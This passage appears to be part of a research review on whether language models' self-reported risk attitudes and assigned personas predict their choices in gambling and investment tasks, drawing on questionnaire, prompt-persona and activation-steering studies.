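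A higher temperature would spread the model's answers out, but only at random, whereas a real person who refuses all financial risk probably also has reasons, habits and savings that fit. People also answer less consistently than models. When Fedyk and colleagues asked for preferences between pairs of assets, 98.7 per cent of GPT-4's answers formed a consistent ranking, compared with 84.4 per cent of the human ones.

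The lottery study cannot measure this spread. Song and colleagues calculated each person's coefficient from age, gender, education and income, so two people with the same four characteristics get the same value. They also ran every simulated choice three times and kept the majority answer, which removes some of the model's variation. If a model picks the gamble 70 per cent of the time, the gamble will be the majority answer 78 per cent of the time.

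To separate accurate averages from stereotypes, researchers would need individual answers from real people to exactly the same questions the model answers. They could then compare the gaps between groups and the spread within them. Groups that contradict common beliefs, such as the women who disliked bonds, are the most informative. The surveys should also be newer than the model's training data, which may include decades of published findings about risk and gender.

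Researchers can also test the effect of gender without human data, by changing a persona from a man to a woman and leaving the job, income and hobbies as they are. This matters for the 400 personas that Liu and colleagues used, because the model that wrote them may have given men and women different jobs and interests. If the label flips when only the gender changes, the model is responding to gender itself. Researchers still need human answers to judge whether the size of that response is realistic.

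## Whether the answers predict the model's choices

A company that wants a model to invest its cash could give the model a risk questionnaire first. The score would help only if models that describe themselves as cautious also invest cautiously. Even in people, self-reported attitudes to risk match actual choices less closely than one might expect.

### The human benchmark

Frey and colleagues' large 2017 study, *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, measured people's risk-taking in several ways. According to Kocielnik and colleagues' summary, people's answers to different risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but their behaviour in each choice task correlated only weakly with those answers and with their behaviour in other tasks.

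Measurement error may account for part of this. An unreliable test cannot correlate strongly with anything, and the standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the task).

With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 (invented values), the observed correlation would be only 0.34.

Chance explains much less of the mismatch in models, because their scores are averages over many runs. In Ouyang and colleagues' survey of 50 models, the average stakes in the Gneezy-Potters bet had a standard deviation of about $2.10 across models, while a typical average had a standard error of about $0.20. If averages this precise still don't match a model's self-reports, the cause is probably something other than random variation between runs, perhaps the wording or format of the questions, or the lack of any common attitude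 behind the answers.

### Do models that call themselves bold choose boldly?

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that models' self-reported preferences "reliably translate into decision-making patterns". The table below compares this conclusion with their results for individual models. It groups models by the label each chose in more than half of its answers to the direct question. Four models had no majority label.

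| Majority label | Models | 0-to-10 question | Stake out of $10 | Eckel-Grossman (1–6) | Share in fund (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 23 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Risk-neutral | 18 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Risk-loving | 5 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 6.9 |

The groups are in the expected order on three of the four measures, but one of those three, the 0-to-10 question, is a self-report. The Eckel-Grossman scores barely differ. The risk-loving group has only five models, so its averages could easily change with a different selection of models.

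The researchers' own regressions used the number of risk-loving, risk-averse and missing answers to the direct question to predict each of the other four measures, with risk-neutral answers as the reference category. The regressions controlled for model size, temperature and differences between model families.

For example, the regressions predict that a model that calls itself risk-loving in all 100 answers will rate itself 3.6 points higher on the 0-to-10 question and stake $82 more than one that always calls itself risk-neutral. They also predict that a model that always calls itself risk-averse will put about 1.6 points less into the stock market fund than a risk-neutral one and score 0.64 lower on the Eckel-Grossman task. All four differences are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

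The $82 is hard to interpret because the regression combines bets with endowments of $10, $100 and $1,000. It is 22 per cent of the average endowment of $370, but it comes mostly from the largest bets, where two models can easily differ by hundreds of dollars.

Each of the three choice tasks has two coefficients, one for risk-loving and one for risk-averse answers. Three of the six are significant with the expected sign. The other three are not significant, and two of them have the wrong sign. For example, models that called themselves risk-averse staked slightly more than those that called themselves risk-neutral. When the researchers used proportions of answers instead of counts, the Eckel-Grossman result was significant only at the weaker 10 per cent level. The association between the label a model gives itself and its choices is therefore too loose to justify the word "reliably".

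The 0-to-10 question predicts the models' choices less well. The table below gives the correlations across the 50 models, calculated from their published average scores without controls.

| | Gneezy-Potters stake | Eckel-Grossman | Share in fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-to-10 question | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Gneezy-Potters stake | | −0.06 | 0.31 |
| Eckel-Grossman | | | 0.22 |

With 50 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only the correlation between the two investment tasks does. Without Baichuan2-7B-Chat, the outlier that always answered 0, the correlations in the first row rise to about 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The self-report predicts choices poorly, but so does any one choice task, which is similar to the pattern Frey and colleagues found in people.

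RakutenAI-7B-Chat, a small model, described itself as risk-neutral in all 100 answers. On the Eckel-Grossman task it always chose option E, as a risk-neutral respondent might. That choice fits a CRRA coefficient between 0 and 0.50. But in the Gneezy-Potters bet it staked $1 every time, where a risk-neutral respondent would stake all $10. A $1 stake implies a coefficient of about 0.63, so no single coefficient fits both choices.

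### Similar scores, different choices

Wang and colleagues found that their six models had similar default scores on the Grable and Lytton scale, so they looked at whether the models also chose between gambles in a similar way. In a typical pair, one gamble offered an even chance of $100 or $200, and the other offered a 60 per cent chance of $120 and a 40 per cent chance of $140.

They fitted a range of utility functions to each model's choices and tested the functions on new pairs:

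| Model | Best-fitting function | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Epstein-Zin | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CRRA | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Epstein-Zin | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CRRA | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Epstein-Zin | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SAHA | 60.1% |

The middle column names the mathematical form of each best-fitting function. The forms differed even between models with similar scores, and many of the functions were not concave, so they don't describe a consistently risk-averse agent. Wang and colleagues say the fitted functions describe a model's attitude to risk in finer detail than the questionnaire does.

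A low percentage can mean two things. The researchers assumed that a model sometimes picks the option with the lower utility, and more often when the two utilities are close:

probability of choosing the risky option = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (U(risky) − U(safe)))).

The number β measures how consistently the model follows its utilities. Suppose the risky option's utility is higher by 0.5. With β = 10, the model chooses that option 99 per cent of the time. With β = 1, it does so 62 per cent of the time, and even the correct utility function would often fail to predict its choice. The DeepSeek model's 60 per cent could therefore reflect either a decision rule that none of the functions captures or a lot of randomness. Asking the same pair repeatedly would help separate the two, because randomness could not be the reason if the model chose the same option every time.

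Two functions with different formulas can rank the same gamble highest in most ordinary cases, so a difference in the best-fitting function also doesn't prove that the questionnaire missed something important. A direct test would be to take pairs of models with equal questionnaire scores and count how often they choose the same gamble.

### Assigned personality traits

A more demanding test is to change a single model and check whether its self-reports and choices change together. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* ran part of this test on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On a 300-item personality questionnaire, the model first described itself as more conscientious and agreeable, and less neurotic, than the average human. In people, conscientiousness and agreeableness tend to go with caution, and low neuroticism with risk-taking, so this self-description does not clearly predict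 whether the model will be cautious or take risks.

To measure risk-taking, the researchers showed the model a series of gambles and had it name the sure amount that it considered equal to each. They then fitted a version of prospect theory in which people misjudge probabilities as well as outcomes. It replaces a probability p with the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

The researchers started their calculation from typical human parameters, which for gains are γ = 0.61 and a value of x^0.88 for x dollars. A person with these parameters would consider a 90 per cent chance of $100 equal to about $68 for certain, well below its average payoff of $90, and a 10 per cent chance of $100 equal to about $15, above its average payoff of $10. The theory can therefore describe someone who is cautious about likely gains but willing to gamble on unlikely ones, which a single questionnaire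 total cannot do.

With no trait assigned, GPT-4o was risk-neutral. Assigning it Big Five traits, above all openness, made its answers risk-averse or risk-loving. Answers from the older GPT-4 Turbo changed in an orderly way when the researchers strengthened or weakened a trait word, but not when they replaced the word with its opposite.

This is fairly good evidence that a description of personality can affect more than a model's answers to personality questionnaires. But naming a sure amount is still close to self-report, because the model states what a gamble is worth to it and doesn't have to choose an option.

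In *The personality illusion* (Han and colleagues, 2025), however, persona prompts changed what models reported about their self-regulation but not how much risk they took in a card game, according to Kocielnik and colleagues' summary.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues found that answers to questions about specific intentions agreed with the models' behaviour only when both were in the same conversation. Even then, the agreement was weak for risk-taking. Agreement within a conversation may arise because the model makes its choice fit its earlier answers. An investor who tests a model in one conversation and uses it in another needs the answers to predict choices across conversations.

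### Changing the model from the inside

A questionnaire prompt and a task prompt differ in many ways besides the type of answer they call for. Kocielnik and colleagues avoided this difficulty in an October 2026 study by changing the model's internal state instead of its prompt.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for two contrasting sets of texts, such as descriptions of bold people and of cautious people, and subtracted one set's average from the other's to get a direction that represents the difference between them. They then added this direction to the activations while the model answered a question, and subtracted it in a second pass. They measured the size of the effect as the gap between the two answers. The same change can be made for a questionnaire item and for a choice task,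 so any difference in the results does not come from a difference in the persona prompt.

They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. Two questionnaires measured self-report:

- *The 30-item DOSPERT*, with ratings from 1 to 7.
- *The 44-item Big Five Inventory*, which never mentions risk. The researchers combined its scores into a profile that is typical of human risk-takers, with high openness and extraversion and low conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism.

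Two tasks measured behaviour:

- *The Columbia Card Task.* The model sees a description of 32 face-down cards and says in advance how many it would turn over. Each gain card earns points, while a loss card ends the round with a large penalty. The model knows how many loss cards there are.
- *The Balloon Analogue Risk Task.* The model says how many times it would pump up a balloon. Each pump earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money is lost.

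The researchers read the answer probabilities directly and compared the two ends of the scale. For the card task, they used the log-odds of turning over more than half the deck. If that probability rises from 20 to 30 per cent, for instance, the log-odds rise by 0.54.

Adding almost anything to a model's activations will change its answers a little, so the researchers also added eight random directions to each model as a control. They counted an effect only if it went in the intended direction and exceeded the average random effect by at least 3.5 standard deviations of the random effects. They averaged each effect over 20 variations of the set-up, which included unrelated roles such as a makeup artist and a political columnist.

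The researchers made the directions in nine ways, grouped below. The medians are in standard deviations of the random effects, so the threshold is 3.5.

| What the direction came from | Behaviour tests passed | Median effect on behaviour | Self-report tests passed | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a person | 0 of 40 | 0.7 (risk), 0.4 (Big Five) | 31 of 40 | 6.6 (risk), 8.9 (Big Five) |
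| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | few | 1.8 |
| Instructions for the task | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 (Big Five Inventory), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |

Directions from descriptions of people changed how the models described themselves but not how they played, whether the descriptions concerned risk or only general personality. Directions from the models' own choices changed how they played but not how they described themselves. The 16 passes in the second row show that the two tasks can detect a change, so insensitive tests alone do not explain the zero in the first row.

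Some of the descriptions resemble the questionnaires, which could account for part of the effect behind the 31 passes but not all of it. One set has a clause for each area of life in DOSPERT, so a model that becomes more likely to endorse such clauses will score higher on DOSPERT. But the descriptions of risk-takers also moved scores on the Big Five Inventory, by a median of 7.1, and the personality profiles moved DOSPERT scores by 8.8.

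### What the directions may really represent

In the researchers' own checks, a direction made from choices in one task kept only 7 per cent of its effect in the other, so it did not represent a general willingness to take risks. This is evidence against reading the second row of the table as a model's true attitude to risk, separate from what it reports.

The reason may lie in how they made these directions. They gave a model many versions of the card task and separated those in which it would turn over many cards from those in which it would turn over few. The versions differ in the number of loss cards and the amounts at stake, so the direction may represent how favourable a version looks rather than how bold the model is. A person who became convinced that a deck was safe would also turn over more cards, but would not become more risk-loving or have any reason to fill in a questionnaire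 differently.

Only the task instructions, in the third row, affected both self-report and behaviour. One of them told the model to "flip as many cards as possible", which combines an attitude to risk with a preference for large numbers. The researchers made 12 further directions for such superficial features, including quantities, answer formats and a tendency to endorse questionnaire items, and removed them. The instructions then kept 64 to 66 per cent of their effect on self-report but only 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour. The remaining behavioural effect no longer passed the threshold at any strength. The directions from the models' own choices kept 74 per cent of their effect on behaviour.

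The list of superficial features is necessarily incomplete, and the researchers point out that a missed feature would make the remaining effect look too large. But taking a risk in this task means turning over many cards, so removing everything related to quantity may also remove part of a genuine attitude to risk.

Increasing the change to as much as eight times its standard strength did not make the descriptions of people affect behaviour. Their average effect stayed between 0 and 1.3. Some models did react, though not always as intended. Qwen, for example, became more cautious in the card task when the researchers added directions meant to make it bolder.

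The study also found that the attitude to risk in a model's answers and the one in its choices can be moved in opposite directions, so a model whose answers are cautious may not make cautious choices.

### The same texts as ordinary prompts

Hardly anyone who uses a persona changes a model's activations, so an appendix to the study is more relevant to questionnaire research. There, the researchers also used the texts from seven of their nine methods as ordinary system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation. They left out the other two because a direction made from a model's own choices has no text to use as a prompt.

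For each text, they calculated the share of its total effect that fell on behaviour:

behavioural share = b / (|b| + |s|),

where b is the effect on behaviour and s the effect on self-report, both in log-odds. A share of 0.5 means equal effects, and 0 means an effect on self-report alone.

| Type of text | As a change to activations | As a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task | 0.12 | 0.51 |
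| Descriptions of a person | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The order is the same in both columns, which suggests that the gap between self-report and behaviour is not limited to internal changes. But the descriptions did have some effect on behaviour when used as prompts. A share of 0.15 means that behaviour moved about 18 per cent as far as self-report did. In OLMo, a Big Five profile had a share of 0.44, so it affected behaviour almost as much as self-report, while in Llama the share was 0.03. These figures assume that log-odds on a questionnaire and in a card game are comparable units, which has not been established.

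Prompts also had much larger effects than internal changes. With the internal change at its standard strength, the median effect of a prompt was 11 times that of the corresponding internal change. For one description of a thrill-seeker, the internal change had about 1 per cent of the prompt's effect on behaviour, rising to 7 per cent at the greatest strength. The result of 0 out of 40 is therefore not evidence that persona prompts have no effect on behaviour. Overall, describing a person in a prompt changes these models' self-reports much more than their behaviour.

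Other features of the study also limit how far the result extends. All four models are small by the standards of 2026, because the researchers needed access to activations, which developers of the leading models do not provide. Each model answered in a single step, without reasoning, although Ministral is a reasoning model. A model that first worked out the chances of drawing a loss card might behave differently. The balloon results use only the roughly 4 per cent of probability that the models assigned to replies beginning with a bare number. Both games require a single decision, whereas a model that manages investments makes many, each depending on the last.

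### Why the studies disagree

The positive results of Ouyang and colleagues come from comparing different models, while the negative results mostly come from changing a single model. Both can be true. Ouyang and colleagues' alignment tuning made the Mistral model rate itself as less willing to take risks and also made it stake less. If developers gave the 50 models different amounts of this kind of tuning, the more heavily tuned ones would tend to describe themselves as cautious and to bet cautiously. This would produce a correlation across models even if a model's self-description had no connection with its choices.

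Conversely, a model's self-report and choices may change together when its prompt changes, while a habit such as answering 7 to every 0-to-10 question hides any relationship across models. Neither type of study can replace the other. Choosing between two models requires the comparison across models, but anyone who wants to adjust one model needs to know how its self-report and choices change with the prompt.

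The persona experiment by Ouyang and colleagues shows how much the answer can differ even between two versions of one model. The table compares the original Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 with the version they tuned for honesty.

| Told to be | Original: 0-to-10 | Original: stake | Honest: 0-to-10 | Honest: stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-loving | 8.04 | $8.76 | 9.87 | $4.01 |
| Risk-neutral | 4.72 | $7.16 | 4.95 | $4.10 |
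| Risk-averse | 3.97 | $1.78 | 3.12 | $4.33 |

In the original model, both the self-report and the stake fall as the instruction becomes more cautious. The self-report falls mostly between risk-loving and risk-neutral, while the stake falls mostly between risk-neutral and risk-averse. In the honest version, the self-report falls by almost seven points, but the stake rises slightly. A researcher who looked only at the self-report would conclude that the honest version follows the persona better than the original does.

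Shared wording explains some of the cases in which self-report and behaviour agree. The card-game instructions worked largely because they mentioned quantities. A "risk-loving agent" might also stake more because the Gneezy-Potters prompt describes a "risky asset", which echoes the label. But matching words cannot be the whole explanation. The Eckel-Grossman prompt does not contain the word "risk", yet the original Mistral model's score on it rose from 3.01 as a risk-averse agent to 5.37 as a risk-loving one, a difference of nearly half the scale. The model apparently connected the label with the spread of the payoffs.

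Training seems to connect self-report and behaviour more closely than prompts do. Kocielnik and colleagues cite *Tell me about yourself* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues found that models trained to make risky choices could then describe themselves as risk-seeking. The training experiments by Wang and colleagues support this, since they also changed questionnaire scores.

However, the questionnaire answers were only partly connected to the choices. The models trained to be strongly risk-loving matched their target on 79 to 86 per cent of new choices among four gambles (guessing would give 25 per cent), but their questionnaire scores had risen by only a few points.

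Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training may strengthen the otherwise weak link between self-report and behaviour, but they did not train any models to test this. If they are right, a questionnaire might reveal more about an attitude that a model acquired in training than about one that a prompt assigns to it. To test this, a researcher could train a model on one kind of risky choice, then compare its self-report with its behaviour in tasks that differ in format and wording from the training data. The control would be the original model, prompted to make equally bold choices.
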